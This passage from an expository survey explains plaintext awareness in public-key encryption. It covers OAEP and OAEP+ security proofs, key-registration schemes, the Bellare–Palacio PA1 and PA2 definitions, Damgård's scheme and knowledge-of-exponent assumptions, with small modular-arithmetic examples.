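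where t is the only unknown. An algorithm by Don Coppersmith solves equations like this efficiently if the unknown is smaller than N^(1/e). With a 1024-bit modulus and e = 3, t can have up to 341 bits, and OAEP's t might have 128. The extractor then computes r from s and t, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker ever queried G at r. With the popular exponent 65,537, however, t would have to be shorter than one bit. Shoup enjoyed the irony that Coppersmith had presented the algorithm as a reason to avoid exponent 3.

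### How OAEP+ blocks the attack

Shoup's own scheme, OAEP+, is IND-CCA2 secure with any one-way trapdoor permutation. The hash of r and x that replaces OAEP's zeros comes from a third random oracle, H′, and stays unmasked:

s = (x XOR G(r)) followed by H′(r, x).

The ciphertext is as long as before. An attacker who changes the message from x to x XOR Δ now also has to supply H′(r, x XOR Δ). The oracle H′ has never received that query, and the attacker can't make it without r. A guess succeeds with probability 2^(-k1). In OAEP, the attacker could leave the zeros unchanged because they are the same for every message.

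Replacing the zeros with a hash of the message alone, H″(x), masked along with the message, isn't enough to make the scheme secure. Shoup claimed in an early draft of his paper that this variant was secure too, until Jean-Sébastien Coron pointed out the error. In the IND-CCA2 game the attacker chose the two possible messages, so it can guess that the challenge contains x0 and compute how the hash changes when x0 becomes x0 XOR Δ. It applies the changes in the message and the hash to s and submits the result. If the decryption oracle accepts, the guess was right, and otherwise the challenge almost certainly contains the other message. Including r in the hash prevents this attack, because the attacker doesn't know r.

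For OAEP+, Shoup proves that an attacker's probability of guessing correctly exceeds 1/2 by at most

I + (q_H′ + q_D)/2^k1 + (q_D + 1)·q_G/2^k0,

where I is the probability that a related algorithm inverts f, q_D is the number of decryption queries, and q_G and q_H′ are the numbers of queries to G and H′. With k0 = k1 = 128, 2^60 hash queries to each oracle and 2^20 decryption queries, the terms after I come to about 2^(-48). So nearly all of the attacker's advantage has to come from inverting f.

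### Partial-domain one-wayness

The standards already used OAEP, but its use with RSA and exponent 65,537 still lacked a security proof. Fujisaki and colleagues supplied one, including David Pointcheval, who had also co-written the 1998 paper.

They noticed that, except by luck, an attacker can reuse the mask G(r\*) only after querying H at s\*. Reusing the mask requires a ciphertext whose r equals r\*. But r\* = t\* XOR H(s\*), which is random to the attacker until it queries H at s\*. Shoup's attacker could read s\* from the challenge, and it did query H there. In general, an attacker either gets nothing from the hidden queries or puts s\* on its own list of H queries, where whoever runs the attacker can pick it out.

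This suggests the assumption they needed. A permutation f is partial-domain one-way if no efficient algorithm can find s from f(s, t) for random s and t. Ordinary one-wayness requires only that no efficient algorithm can find s and t together. The new condition is stronger, since any algorithm that finds both also finds s. Shoup's f is one-way but not partial-domain one-way, because its output includes s in the clear.

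Under this assumption, the 1994 extractor also works for attackers who hold a challenge. The proof allows only one ciphertext in the list C, as in the IND-CCA2 game, so it establishes a restricted form of the 1998 definition. The 1994 error bound required no assumption about f, but Fujisaki and colleagues write that they can bound their extractor's success only relative to a computational assumption. An attacker who could recover s\* from the challenge might make valid ciphertexts that no extractor could decrypt. So when an attacker has someone else's ciphertext, whether it knows the plaintexts of the ciphertexts it makes depends on how hard f is to partially invert.

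Their main theorem says what follows if some attacker has advantage ε (on the scale from 0 to 1) in the IND-CCA2 game. There is then an algorithm that receives f(s, t) and outputs a list of at most q_H strings, where q_H is the number of queries to H, such that s is on the list with probability at least

ε/2 − (q_D·q_G + q_D + q_G)/2^k0 − q_D/2^k1.

The list is simply the attacker's H queries. The algorithm's running time is the attacker's plus about q_G·q_H evaluations of f.

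### Why the assumption holds for RSA

Fujisaki and colleagues prove that for RSA, partial-domain one-wayness is equivalent to ordinary one-wayness, provided that t takes up less than half of the input, so it need not be a separate assumption. The proof uses the multiplicative property that Bleichenbacher's attack exploited.

Suppose some algorithm can recover all of an RSA plaintext m except its last k0 bits. We can run it on the ciphertext of m, then multiply that ciphertext by α^e for a random number α and run the algorithm again. The new ciphertext encrypts αm modulo N, so the second run gives all but the last k0 bits of αm modulo N. The two missing pieces are small, and they satisfy a linear equation modulo N.

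Here is a decimal example, with N = 3233, m = 1234 and α = 100. Suppose the algorithm finds everything except the last digit. On the first ciphertext it returns 123. Since 123,400 leaves remainder 546 on division by 3233, it returns 54 on the second. If the missing digits are u and v, then

100·(1230 + u) = 540 + v modulo 3233.

Because 123,000 leaves remainder 146, this becomes 146 + 100u = 540 + v. The only digits that fit are u = 4 and v = 6, so m = 1234.

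With real keys there are too many possible endings to try. But the equation describes points on a two-dimensional lattice (a regular grid), and an algorithm by Gauss finds the small solution quickly. This solution is unique for all but a fraction of at most 2^(2·k0+6)/N of the possible values of α. If N has 2048 bits and k0 is 128, that fraction is about one in 2^1785.

### How much the repaired proof guarantees

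The proof for RSA runs the attacker twice, and both runs have to succeed, which squares the probability of success. According to Fujisaki and colleagues, an attacker with advantage ε can be turned into an algorithm that inverts RSA with probability about ε²/4, and a more intricate proof improves this to about ε². Each run also returns a list of candidates for s, and the inverter has to try every pair from the two lists. Its running time is about twice the attacker's, plus on the order of q_H·(q_H + 2q_G) lattice computations.

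If an attacker makes 2^60 queries to each hash function, the inverter built from it needs about 3 × 2^120 lattice computations. Even if the attacker won every game, the inverter would be much slower than factoring a 1024-bit modulus, so Pointcheval called for a much longer modulus.

Even for ordinary keys, the theorem rules out attacks that make few hash queries, because the inverter's running time grows with the number of queries. Shoup's attack makes two, both to H. If an attack this simple worked against OAEP with RSA, the inverter could use it to break RSA in little more than twice the attacker's time. At practical key sizes, the theorem does not rule out an attack that involves an enormous amount of hashing. Shoup thought the looser proof might be a reason to prefer OAEP+, and he gave a much tighter proof for both schemes with exponent 3.

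After two rounds of correction, cryptographers had reason to wonder whether the new proof had gaps too. *Beyond Provable Security Verifiable IND-CCA Security of OAEP*, published in 2011 by Gilles Barthe and colleagues, gives a version that anyone can verify by running a small proof checker. It confirmed that OAEP is IND-CCA2 secure under partial-domain one-wayness and fixed what the abstract calls "minor glitches" in the published proofs. The crucial step, according to Barthe and colleagues, is handling the hash queries that an attacker causes indirectly, by making the decryption oracle hash something. Shoup had noted that the 1994 argument left out these queries.

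### RSA-OAEP today

RSA-OAEP is IND-CCA2 secure in the random oracle model if RSA is hard to invert. Designers still use it as a benchmark. For example, *DM-RSA-OAEP* (2026) describes a scheme that uses two moduli to detect hardware faults, and derives the scheme's IND-CCA2 security from that of ordinary RSA-OAEP.

The condition on RSA is in more doubt than it was in 2001. A large enough quantum computer could invert RSA, and American and British authorities aim to move to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the new post-quantum standards were unaffected and the public faced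 no immediate threat.

The other condition is the random oracle. *Instantiability of RSA-OAEP under Chosen-Plaintext Attack* (Kiltz, O'Neill and Smith, 2010) showed that OAEP with RSA can at least be IND-CPA secure without one. The proof assumes that nobody who sees N = pq can tell which primes divide (p − 1)(q − 1). A normal exponent e shares no factor with that number. If e divides p − 1, many inputs give the same output, so the ciphertext doesn't contain enough information to determine the message. Since nobody can distinguish these defective keys from normal ones, an attacker can't do noticeably better with normal keys. The proof also needs a suitable choice of G and much larger parameters than people use in practice.

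IND-CCA2 security is harder to prove without random oracles. Kiltz and colleagues cite a result by Kiltz and Krzysztof Pietrzak that no black-box proof can derive IND-CCA2 security for OAEP from any property that a truly random permutation would also have. That leaves proofs that use something special about RSA or make assumptions about how the hash functions work internally. One route they suggest is to show that OAEP with RSA is plaintext aware in the standard model, which together with their IND-CPA result would give IND-CCA2.

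## The 2003 definition: senders who register a key

In the 1994 and 1998 definitions, the extractor reads the creator's queries to a random oracle. Herzog, Liskov and Micali (2003), in *Plaintext Awareness via Key Registration*, objected to this dependence. A designer can sometimes replace a random oracle with a real function, but they saw no hope of doing so here, because plaintext awareness relies on the creator having to query the oracle as well as on the oracle's randomness. Even a creator that tries not to know what it is doing has to write out every bit of each query. They described the oracle as a magical "window" into the encrypting algorithm that forces it to disclose part of its internal state, which an ordinary hash function does not do.

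Herzog (2004), in the doctoral thesis *Computational Soundness for Standard Assumptions of Formal Cryptography*, points out that if the oracle were run as a real service, everyone would have to contact it for each encryption and decryption. Anyone who ran the service or tapped the line would see the queries and could work out the messages.

The 2003 paper's other complaint was that plaintext awareness had found no important new use. It implied IND-CCA2 security, but by then Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup, and separately Amit Sahai, had built IND-CCA2 schemes without random oracles.

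### A key for the sender

Herzog and colleagues replace the oracle with a registration authority, which each sender deals with only once. In ordinary public-key encryption only the receiver needs a key pair, but here the sender also has one and registers its public key. The authorities that certify public keys already check that applicants hold the matching secret keys, so registration seemed a natural job for them.

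The receiver's public key consists of two encryption keys, e1 and e2, and a random string σ. The sender generates a public key e3 and a secret key d3, and registers e3 by giving the authority a zero-knowledge proof of knowledge of d3. This convinces the authority that the sender knows d3 but teaches it nothing else about the key. To send a message, the sender then does the following:

1. Encrypt the message separately under e1, e2 and e3, giving c1, c2 and c3.
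2. Write a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof π, using σ, that all three ciphertexts contain the same message.
3. Send c1, c2, c3 and π.

The receiver checks that the message came from whoever registered e3, checks π, and decrypts c1.

The sender's key is new, but the two receiver keys come from earlier schemes by Naor and Yung and by Sahai. In the proof of IND-CCA2 security, an algorithm trying to break one receiver key can use the secret half of the other to answer decryption queries.

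### How the extractor opens the third ciphertext

The extractor rewinds the creator to the moment of registration and extracts d3, as with any proof of knowledge. It then checks π, outputs the error symbol if π is invalid, and otherwise decrypts c3 with d3. A valid π means that c3 encrypts the same message as c1, so the extractor and the receiver get the same result.

For example, take powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every 11 steps, and suppose the creator's secret key is 7 and its public key is 2^7 = 13. In a simple registration protocol, the creator picks a random r and sends 2^r, the authority replies with a random number a, and the creator answers r + 7a modulo 11. If r = 5, the answer to a = 1 is 1. The extractor rewinds, asks a = 2 instead, and gets 8. The difference between the answers is the secret key, 7. (A full protocol needs extra steps to stay zero-knowledge when the authority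 cheats.)

Suppose c3 is the pair (8, 3), an ElGamal encryption of 6, where 2^3 = 8 and 6·13^3 = 3 modulo 23. The extractor computes 8^7 = 12 and divides 3 by 12, also modulo 23, which gives 6.

The extractor can send its second challenge because registration is interactive, even though sending a ciphertext is not. It extracts nothing from the proof π, which only has to show that a statement is true, so the receiver can choose σ.

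An attacker who intercepts Alice's ciphertext might try to pass it off as their own. They could keep c1 and c2, but would need a new proof and a new c3 that encrypts the same unknown message under their own registered key. The scheme uses non-malleable proofs to stop them from adapting Alice's proof.

### What the definition requires

Let X be whoever registered the sending key, either the creator A or an honest user. For every A and each choice of X, there must be an efficient extractor S such that, for all sufficiently large security parameters k,

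Pr[ S(h, c, e_r, e_X) = D(c, d_r, e_X) ] ≥ 1 − ν(k),

where ν is negligible. Here e_r and d_r are the receiver's public and secret keys, e_X is the key that X registered with an honest authority, and c is the ciphertext that A outputs, with a decryption oracle to help it. The history h comes from a tape on which A has to record every input, message and coin flip.

Unlike the universal extractor of 1994, S can depend on A, because S needs A's code to rerun the registration. Herzog notes that a single extractor would also work if it were given A's code along with A's history.

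The experiment takes h after registration but before A makes c, so the extractor gets none of the coins used to make c. In the random-oracle definitions, by contrast, the extractor's extra information was about how the creator made the ciphertext.

If an honest user registered the key, the extractor always outputs the error symbol. Encryption uses only public keys, so anyone can make a ciphertext in Alice's name, and the extractor can't get Alice's secret key from a forger who doesn't have it. The scheme therefore needs authenticated channels, which tell the receiver who sent a ciphertext. The receiver then rejects the forgery, so the error symbol is the right output. Herzog later replaced the channels with digital signatures. The sender also registers a signature key, proves knowledge of its secret half, and signs every ciphertext.

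The thesis also adds an "ally", an algorithm that reads the creator's history and sends back encryptions of messages the creator may not know. For example, a protocol might give an attacker a large graph and an encryption of a route that visits each point once. Such a route can be very hard to find, so the attacker could not have got the same ciphertext by choosing a message and encrypting it.

### If the authority is dishonest

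Herzog and colleagues separately require IND-CCA2 security between an honest sender and an honest receiver, even when the attacker runs the registration authority. Their scheme meets this requirement because the authority learns nothing about d3 during registration and is not involved in encryption afterwards.

Plaintext awareness depends on the authority, because a dishonest one could list a key without asking for a proof. In the ElGamal example, someone could pick a random power of 2 as a public key without knowing the exponent. The extractor would then find no secret key in the creator's history, so it couldn't open c3.

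### Attackers with a fixed list of moves

To answer their second complaint, Herzog and colleagues applied plaintext awareness to a model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983. In the Dolev–Yao model, messages are symbolic expressions rather than strings of bits. The attacker controls the network but can make new messages in only four ways: joining two messages, splitting a joined pair, encrypting with a public key, and decrypting with a secret key it has. Because there are so few operations, software can often check whether a protocol is secure.

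In 1995, Gavin Lowe found a flaw in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, in which two parties identify themselves by exchanging encrypted random numbers. Herzog illustrates it with a customer who contacts a crooked merchant. The merchant decrypts the customer's opening message, re-encrypts it for her bank, and forwards to her the bank's reply, which is encrypted for her. She decrypts the reply and returns the bank's random number to the merchant, who uses it to impersonate her. Lowe fixed this by putting the bank's name in the reply, so a customer expecting the merchant's name would notice.

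This works only if the merchant can't change a name inside a ciphertext. An attacker in the Dolev–Yao model can't make such a change, but a real attacker might be able to if the encryption is malleable.

Herzog and colleagues prove that with plaintext-aware encryption, a real attacker has only a negligible chance of producing any given message that the four moves don't allow. Their proof requires that everyone has registered with an honest authority and that the messages the attacker sees don't include a loop of keys that encrypt one another's secret keys.

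The proof takes the forbidden message apart. The attacker can split a joined pair, or run the extractor on a ciphertext to get its contents. At least one part must also be forbidden, since otherwise the attacker could have built the whole message with allowed moves. Repeating this leads to a single random number or secret key that the attacker shouldn't have, so the attacker must have guessed it or broken the encryption.

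The 2003 paper says in its introduction that this application requires the full power of plaintext awareness, but ends by saying that it is unknown whether something weaker would do. A year later, Herzog showed that IND-CCA2 security is enough, even for stronger versions of the result that let the attacker choose which forbidden message to aim for. The merchant's case suggests why. If the merchant could change the name in the bank's reply, an attacker in the IND-CCA2 game could change a challenge ciphertext the same way and submit the result to the decryption oracle, which would return the bank's random number.

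### What registration costs

Herzog and colleagues assume that users register one at a time, in person and without interruption. Otherwise an attacker might relay the authority's questions to Alice while she is registering elsewhere, and pass off her answers as their own.

Senders also lose some anonymity, because each message is tied to a registered key. They can register several keys, and Herzog adds that the authority doesn't need to know who they are. But anyone can still link messages sent under the same key. A sender who uses an unregistered key still gets IND-CCA2 security but not plaintext awareness.

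The scheme also weakens secrecy, because a thief who steals the sender's computer and finds d3 can read everything the sender ever sent under that key. Normally, once a sender has encrypted a message and deleted the original, neither the sender nor a later thief can recover it from the ciphertext.

The original scheme was also slow, because π is a general-purpose proof. Chow, Franklin and Zhang later found an efficient version in *Practical Dual-Receiver Encryption*. Dual-receiver encryption lets two people decrypt the same ciphertext, each with their own secret key. In their scheme, the sender is the second receiver.

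The scheme uses a pairing, a function e for which e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). The receiver has a secret exponent x1 and a public value u1 = g^x1, and the sender has x2 and u2 = g^x2. To encrypt, the sender picks a random r, publishes c = g^r, and multiplies the message by the mask e(u1, u2)^r. The receiver can compute the mask as e(c, u2)^x1 and the sender can compute it as e(c, u1)^x2, since both equal e(g, g)^(x1·x2·r). Two further values let anyone check that the ciphertext is well formed, and a one-time signature protects the whole ciphertext.

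Even someone with both secret keys can't make a ciphertext that the two keys decrypt differently, so the scheme doesn't need π. The only zero-knowledge proof left is the one at registration. A ciphertext contains four group elements plus the signature and its key. Chow and colleagues estimate that a version built on Groth–Sahai, an efficient proof system, would need nearly a hundred group elements. But their definition of plaintext awareness covers only keys that the ciphertext's creator registered itself, so it leaves out ciphertexts made in someone else's name.

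### Knowledge as a condition of sending

Suppose Bob has registered a key under the 2003 scheme. A friend encrypts a message under the receiver's keys and Bob's public key, then gives Bob the ciphertext. Bob forwards it without decrypting it, and the receiver accepts it. Under this definition, Bob knows the message because he can decrypt c3 with d3. If the friend had used OAEP instead, Bob could not have decrypted the ciphertext.

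Bob still has knowledge in the sense of being able to output something, like the machine that can compute g^(x+1). But he can do this only because the system requires every sender to hold a key to whatever they send. Similarly, a shipping company might require customers to keep a key to each container, but it would learn very little from this about whether they had looked at the cargo.

Bob might also delete d3 after registering, which would leave him unable to read his friend's message. The definition can't represent this case because it assumes that creators record everything and never erase it. Herzog defends the assumption by arguing that keeping records doesn't make an attacker weaker. That is a good reason if the aim is to rule out attacks, but a weaker one for describing what a sender knows, because real senders lose keys.

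Decryption queries can be answered wherever the ability to decrypt came from. But its source matters if we want to know whether making a valid ciphertext takes knowledge of the plaintext, because the registration rule supplies that knowledge in advance. Perhaps for this reason, Birkett and Dent call the 2004 definition, which has no registration, the first that a scheme could meet in the standard model.

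## The 2004 definition: extraction from the adversary's own code and coins

Without a random oracle or a registration authority, a ciphertext creator doesn't have to disclose anything. In *Towards plaintext-aware public-key encryption without random oracles*, Bellare and Palacio (2004) therefore let the extractor see the creator's coins, as Bellare and Rogaway had suggested in 1994. If the creator picked a message and encrypted it, the extractor can rerun the creator with the same coins and read off the message. An eavesdropper can't do this because they don't have the coins.

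### Real and fake decryption

The definition compares two games that differ only in who answers the creator's decryption queries:

1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the creator A the public key.
2. A submits ciphertexts one at a time and gets an answer to each. In the real game, the answers come from the decryption algorithm, which has the secret key. In the fake game, they come from an extractor A\*, which has the public key, A's coins, the ciphertext and its own notes on earlier queries.
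3. A outputs a string x.
4. A distinguisher D, which is another efficient algorithm, reads x and outputs 0 or 1.

D's advantage is

| Pr[D outputs 1 in the real game] − Pr[D outputs 1 in the fake game] |.

A scheme is PA1 if for every efficient creator A there is an efficient extractor A\* such that every efficient D has a negligible advantage. PA0 is the same except that A can submit only one ciphertext.

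The 1994 and 1998 definitions counted how often the extractor's answer matched the true decryption. Under the 2004 definition, a wrong answer matters only if D can detect it from A's output, without the secret key. Myers, Sergi and shelat, in *Blackbox Construction of A More Than Non-Malleable CCA1 Encryption Scheme*, use a stricter version that requires every answer to be correct, except with negligible probability. Birkett works with the looser version because it is easier to achieve and is still enough for the security proofs.

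In the PA1 game, A receives nothing during its run except the answers to its queries, and in the fake game those come from A\*. A\* also has the coins A has yet to use, which someone watching A run would not normally see. So before answering the first query, A\* can work out what A would do next in response to any answer. In principle, it could choose its answers with A's later behaviour in mind.

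### A separate extractor for each creator

OAEP has one extractor for all creators because they all leave the same kind of record, a list of hash queries. Coins have no standard format. One program might use the bits 0110 as part of a message, another might use them as an exponent, and a third might ignore them.

The 2004 definition therefore lets the extractor A\* depend on the ciphertext creator A. A\* can contain A's code, along with anything else that helps to interpret A's coins. Birkett and Dent describe this dependence as the key insight that made a standard-model definition possible.

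The 2004 definition also changes what it means to know a plaintext. A creator now knows its plaintexts if some modified version of it, with the same inputs and coins, would output the messages as well as the ciphertexts. Proofs of knowledge use a similar idea, but their extractor is a procedure that we can apply to any prover. PA1 requires only that a suitable A\* exists and gives no method for constructing it from A, so someone could have a creator's complete code and still be unable to find out what it knows. We shouldn't expect a method that always works, because Nir Bitansky and colleagues later showed that, if a strong form of program obfuscation is possible, extraction fails for some creators that receive arbitrary extra information.

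Although A\* can contain anything, nobody can write the right plaintexts into it in advance, because the challenger picks the keys at random after A and A\* have been chosen.

A more practical problem is that extractors for different creators are hard to combine. Myers and colleagues give the example of taking a PA1 scheme, generating two key pairs, and having each sender flip a coin to decide which public key to use. They knew of no proof that the new scheme is PA1, though it seems that it should be, with one extractor for each key. The difficulty is that each extractor is guaranteed to work only for a creator whose other decryption queries it also answers, and here the creator can switch back and forth between the keys.

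The same difficulty separates PA0 from PA1. In the argument for the 1994 definition, the attacker and the extractor together formed a new creator, whose output was the next decryption query. The same extractor K worked at each stage, so the running times were simply added together. Under PA0, each new creator needs a new extractor, whose running time is known only to be polynomial in the creator's. If it is the square of the creator's and the original creator takes 1,000 steps, the extractor for the first query takes a million, the one for the second takes 10^12, and the one for the tenth takes 10^3072. So the argument works for any fixed number of queries, but not for a number that grows with the key length. PA1 avoids this by requiring a single extractor that handles all of A's queries.

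### From PA1 to IND-CCA1

Bellare and Palacio proved that a scheme that is both PA1 and IND-CPA secure is also IND-CCA1 secure. An IND-CCA1 attacker makes all its decryption queries in the first stage, before it receives the challenge, so we can treat that stage as a ciphertext creator. The creator's output x consists of the attacker's saved state and the two messages it has chosen.

Let D flip a coin to choose which of the two messages to encrypt, run the second half of the attack, and output 1 if the attacker guesses correctly. If the attacker did noticeably better with real decryptions than with the extractor's answers, D would distinguish the two games, which PA1 rules out. So the attacker wins about as often in the fake game, which doesn't require the secret key. Someone with only the public key can therefore choose the attacker's coins, give them to the extractor, and run the whole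 attack. That person would win the IND-CPA game about as often as the original attacker wins the IND-CCA1 game.

The theorem is less informative than its counterpart for OAEP. Somebody with a working attack on OAEP could follow the proof and write down an algorithm that inverts f. Somebody with an IND-CCA1 attack on a PA1 scheme would know that an IND-CPA attack exists, but might not be able to write it down, because they might not be able to find the extractor. The theorem still rules out IND-CCA1 attacks on PA1 schemes that are IND-CPA secure, since that only requires the extractor to exist.

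### Damgård's scheme

Bellare and Palacio used a scheme that Ivan Damgård had proposed in 1991 to meet the definition. It is ElGamal encryption with an extra number in each ciphertext. In plain ElGamal, any two elements of the group form a valid ciphertext, so an adversary can easily make one without knowing the message. The extra number makes valid ciphertexts rare, as the zeros do in OAEP.

The receiver has two secret exponents, x1 and x2, and publishes g^x1 and g^x2. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random exponent y and sends three numbers:

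(g^y, (g^x1)^y, m·(g^x2)^y).

The receiver raises the first number to the power x1 and checks that the result equals the second. If it doesn't, the ciphertext is invalid. Otherwise the receiver raises the first number to the power x2 and divides the third number by the result to get m.

For example, work modulo 23 with g = 2, whose powers repeat every 11 steps. Let the secret exponents be 3 and 5. The public values are 2^3 = 8 and 2^5 = 9. To encrypt the message 13 with y = 4, the sender computes the following:

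- 2^4 = 16
- 8^4 = 2
- 9^4 = 6, and 13·6 = 9

The ciphertext is (16, 2, 9). The receiver checks that 16^3 = 2, computes 16^5 = 6, and divides 9 by 6 to get 13.

Anyone who knows the exponent 4 can recover the message by computing 9^4 = 6 from the public key and dividing the third number, 9, by 6. This includes a creator that never chose a message, for example one that picked the exponent 4, computed 16 and 2, and then wrote down 9 at random as the third number. It still knows the plaintext under the definition, because it has everything needed to compute 13.

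Somebody who writes down 16 without choosing an exponent still needs the matching second number. A guess is right one time in 11 in this small group, and would practically never be right in a group of cryptographic size.

### The Diffie–Hellman knowledge assumption

The first two numbers in a valid ciphertext have the form (B, B^a), where a is secret and g^a is public. In the example, a = 3, g^a = 8, and the pair is (16, 2). The obvious way to make such a pair is to choose an exponent b and raise both g and g^a to that power. Damgård's Diffie–Hellman knowledge (DHK) assumption is that this is essentially the only way.

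More precisely, let A be an efficient algorithm that receives g and g^a, for a random a, and outputs a pair (B, W). The assumption is that for every such A there is an efficient extractor that receives the same inputs and coins and outputs an exponent b such that

Pr[ W = B^a and g^b ≠ B ] ≤ ν(k),

where ν is negligible. So whenever A succeeds in making a valid pair, the extractor almost always finds the exponent. If the pair is not valid, the extractor can output anything.

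This is the one-query form, which Bellare and Palacio call DHK0. They also introduced a many-query form, DHK1, in which A submits pairs one at a time, receives the extractor's exponent for each, and can use earlier answers to make the next pair. A ciphertext creator can adapt in the same way, for example by using a decrypted message to choose its next exponent.

Given DHK1, the plaintext extractor for Damgård's scheme is simple. When the creator submits (Y, W, U), the plaintext extractor does the following:

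1. Run the DHK1 extractor on the pair (Y, W) to get an exponent y.
2. Check that g^y = Y and (g^x1)^y = W. If either check fails, output the error symbol.
3. Otherwise, output U divided by (g^x2)^y.

The creator also sees the second public value, g^x2, which does not appear in the assumption. The proof can treat this value as part of the creator's coins, but it has to do so without using x2, since anyone with x2 can decrypt. Modulo 23, the proof can produce the 9 by squaring a random number, in this case 3 or 20, neither of which reveals that the exponent is 5.

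Bellare and Palacio proved that Damgård's scheme is PA0 under DHK0 and PA1 under DHK1, and they proved the same for a "lite" version of a scheme by Cramer and Shoup. Damgård's scheme is also IND-CPA secure if nobody can distinguish g^(xy) from a random group element when given g^x and g^y. Together, these results made Damgård's scheme the most efficient at the time with a proof of IND-CCA1 security.

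The proof assumes knowledge of exponents, in the form of DHK1, and derives knowledge of plaintexts from it. The 1994 proof for OAEP didn't have to assume any knowledge. Anyone who doubts that every creator of a Damgård ciphertext knows the message in it therefore has reason to doubt DHK1 too.

### Doubling a message nobody has read

Suppose an attacker intercepts the ciphertext (16, 2, 9) and doubles the last number. The result, (16, 2, 18), is valid because the check involves only the first two numbers. It decrypts to 18 divided by 6, which is 3 modulo 23, or twice the original message, 13. The attacker doesn't know either message or the exponent.

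So Damgård's scheme is PA1 but malleable, and, like unpadded RSA, it isn't IND-CCA2 secure. PA1, like the 1994 definition, doesn't cover attackers who hold somebody else's ciphertext.

PA2 adds an encryption oracle, which has to encrypt messages that the creator doesn't know. In the 1998 definition, the creator chose the messages, and the definition hid them from the extractor. Hiding them no longer works, because an extractor with the creator's coins can rerun the creator and see which messages it requested. If the creator had requested an encryption of 13 and then submitted (16, 2, 18), the extractor could answer 3. Birkett examined the simpler version of PA2, in which the creator chooses the messages, and showed that, together with IND-CPA security, it doesn't imply IND-CCA2.

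Bellare and Palacio therefore introduced another algorithm, the plaintext creator P. The ciphertext creator A sends P a string, and P responds by choosing a message. The challenger encrypts the message, gives the ciphertext to A, and adds it to a list. A can influence the message through the string without knowing what P chose. P represents the other people whose encrypted messages an attacker might intercept or prompt them to send.

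The extractor receives the list as well as A's coins, so it can still follow what A does. It doesn't receive P's messages or the coins used to encrypt them. A may not submit a ciphertext from the list for decryption. A scheme is PA2 if for every A there is an extractor A\* such that, for every P and every D, D's advantage is negligible.

### Why the extractor comes before the plaintext creator

In this definition, one extractor has to work for every plaintext creator. Suppose A requests one ciphertext, doubles its last number, submits the result, and outputs half the answer. If the plaintext creator P always returns the message 13, A outputs 13 in the real game. An extractor that could depend on P could have 13 written into its code and answer 26, so A would output 13 in the fake game too.

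If P is instead a plaintext creator that always returns 6, the ciphertext with exponent 4 is (16, 2, 13), and A submits (16, 2, 3), which decrypts to 12. The same extractor must then return 12. If it were correct in both cases, it could distinguish encryptions of 13 from encryptions of 6 without the secret key, which would contradict IND-CPA security in a group of cryptographic size. So the extractor must fail for at least one of the two plaintext creators, and a distinguisher that checks for the expected message will detect this. Damgård's scheme is therefore not PA2.

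Birkett and Dent once claimed that a single plaintext creator would be enough to prove IND-CCA2 security. It receives two messages from A and, based on a single coin flip, always returns the first or always returns the second. They later found a counterexample, which starts with an IND-CCA2 scheme that meets this weaker definition, puts a 0 in front of every ciphertext, and has decryption ignore that bit. The new scheme isn't IND-CCA2 secure, because an attacker can change the 0 to a 1 and have the challenge decrypted. But it still meets the weaker definition, because the extractor can answer this query by flipping its own coin and returning one of the two messages. Half the time it returns the wrong one, but nobody can tell, because only P has a record of which message was encrypted.

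The extractor in this example passes without knowing the plaintext because the definition tests whether a distinguisher can notice a mistake. The problem disappears if the extractor must work both for a plaintext creator P0 that always returns the first message and for a plaintext creator P1 that always returns the second, because a distinguisher built for either one can recognise a wrong answer.

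P0 and P1 are also all that the proof of IND-CCA2 security needs. Take an attacker in the IND-CCA2 game, and treat the whole attack as a ciphertext creator that outputs its final guess. When the attacker chooses two messages for the challenge, they go to the plaintext creator. Four versions of the game are then possible, with P0 or P1 and with real or fake decryption:

1. With P0, the attacker behaves almost the same whether decryption is real or fake, because the scheme is PA2.
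2. With fake decryption, the attacker behaves almost the same with P0 as with P1, because this version doesn't use the secret key and the scheme is IND-CPA secure.
3. With P1, the attacker again behaves almost the same whether decryption is fake or real, because the scheme is PA2.

So with real decryption, the attacker can hardly tell P0 from P1, which is what IND-CCA2 security requires. The argument needs the same extractor in all three steps. If P0 and P1 had different extractors, the attacker might notice the change from one extractor to the other, and IND-CPA security couldn't rule that out.

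Birkett calls this the fundamental theorem of plaintext awareness. In 2004 it had no examples in the standard model. Two years later, Dent gave the first PA2 proof, for the full Cramer–Shoup scheme.

### An assumption that is hard to refute

The proofs of plaintext awareness depend on DHK, an unusual kind of assumption. Most cryptographic assumptions say that no efficient algorithm can solve some problem, such as factoring large numbers. If such an assumption is false, someone can show this by solving the problem efficiently. In 2003, Naor argued that cryptographers should classify assumptions by how easily they could be disproved, and pointed out that assumptions like DHK would be hard to disprove even if they were false.

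Under DHK, every algorithm that makes valid pairs has an extractor. To refute it, somebody would have to find such an algorithm and prove that none of the infinitely many possible extractors works for it. Presenting a program and saying that nobody can see how to get the exponent out of it isn't enough, because DHK only requires that an extractor exist.

Nevertheless, in 2004 Bellare and Palacio refuted a closely related assumption in *The Knowledge-of-Exponent Assumptions and 3-Round Zero-Knowledge Protocols*. They call Damgård's assumption KEA1, for knowledge of exponent, and the one they refuted KEA2. Satoshi Hada and Toshiaki Tanaka introduced KEA2 in 1998 to prove that a three-message zero-knowledge protocol was sound. Hada and Tanaka corrected a flaw in their formal statement of it in 1999, and Bellare and Palacio refuted the corrected version.

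In KEA2, the algorithm receives g, g^a, g^b and g^(ab), and has to output a pair (C, C^b). There are two obvious ways to do this. The algorithm can choose c and output either (g^c, (g^b)^c) or ((g^a)^c, (g^(ab))^c). Under KEA2, these are the only ways, so an extractor can always find a c for which C is either g^c or (g^a)^c.

But an algorithm can combine the two methods by multiplication. It can output C = g·g^a and g^b·g^(ab), and the second value equals C^b. For example, with g = 2, a = 3 and b = 5 in the group modulo 23, the inputs g, g^a, g^b and g^(ab) are 2, 8, 9 and 16. The algorithm outputs 2·8 = 16 and 9·16 = 6, which is 16^5.

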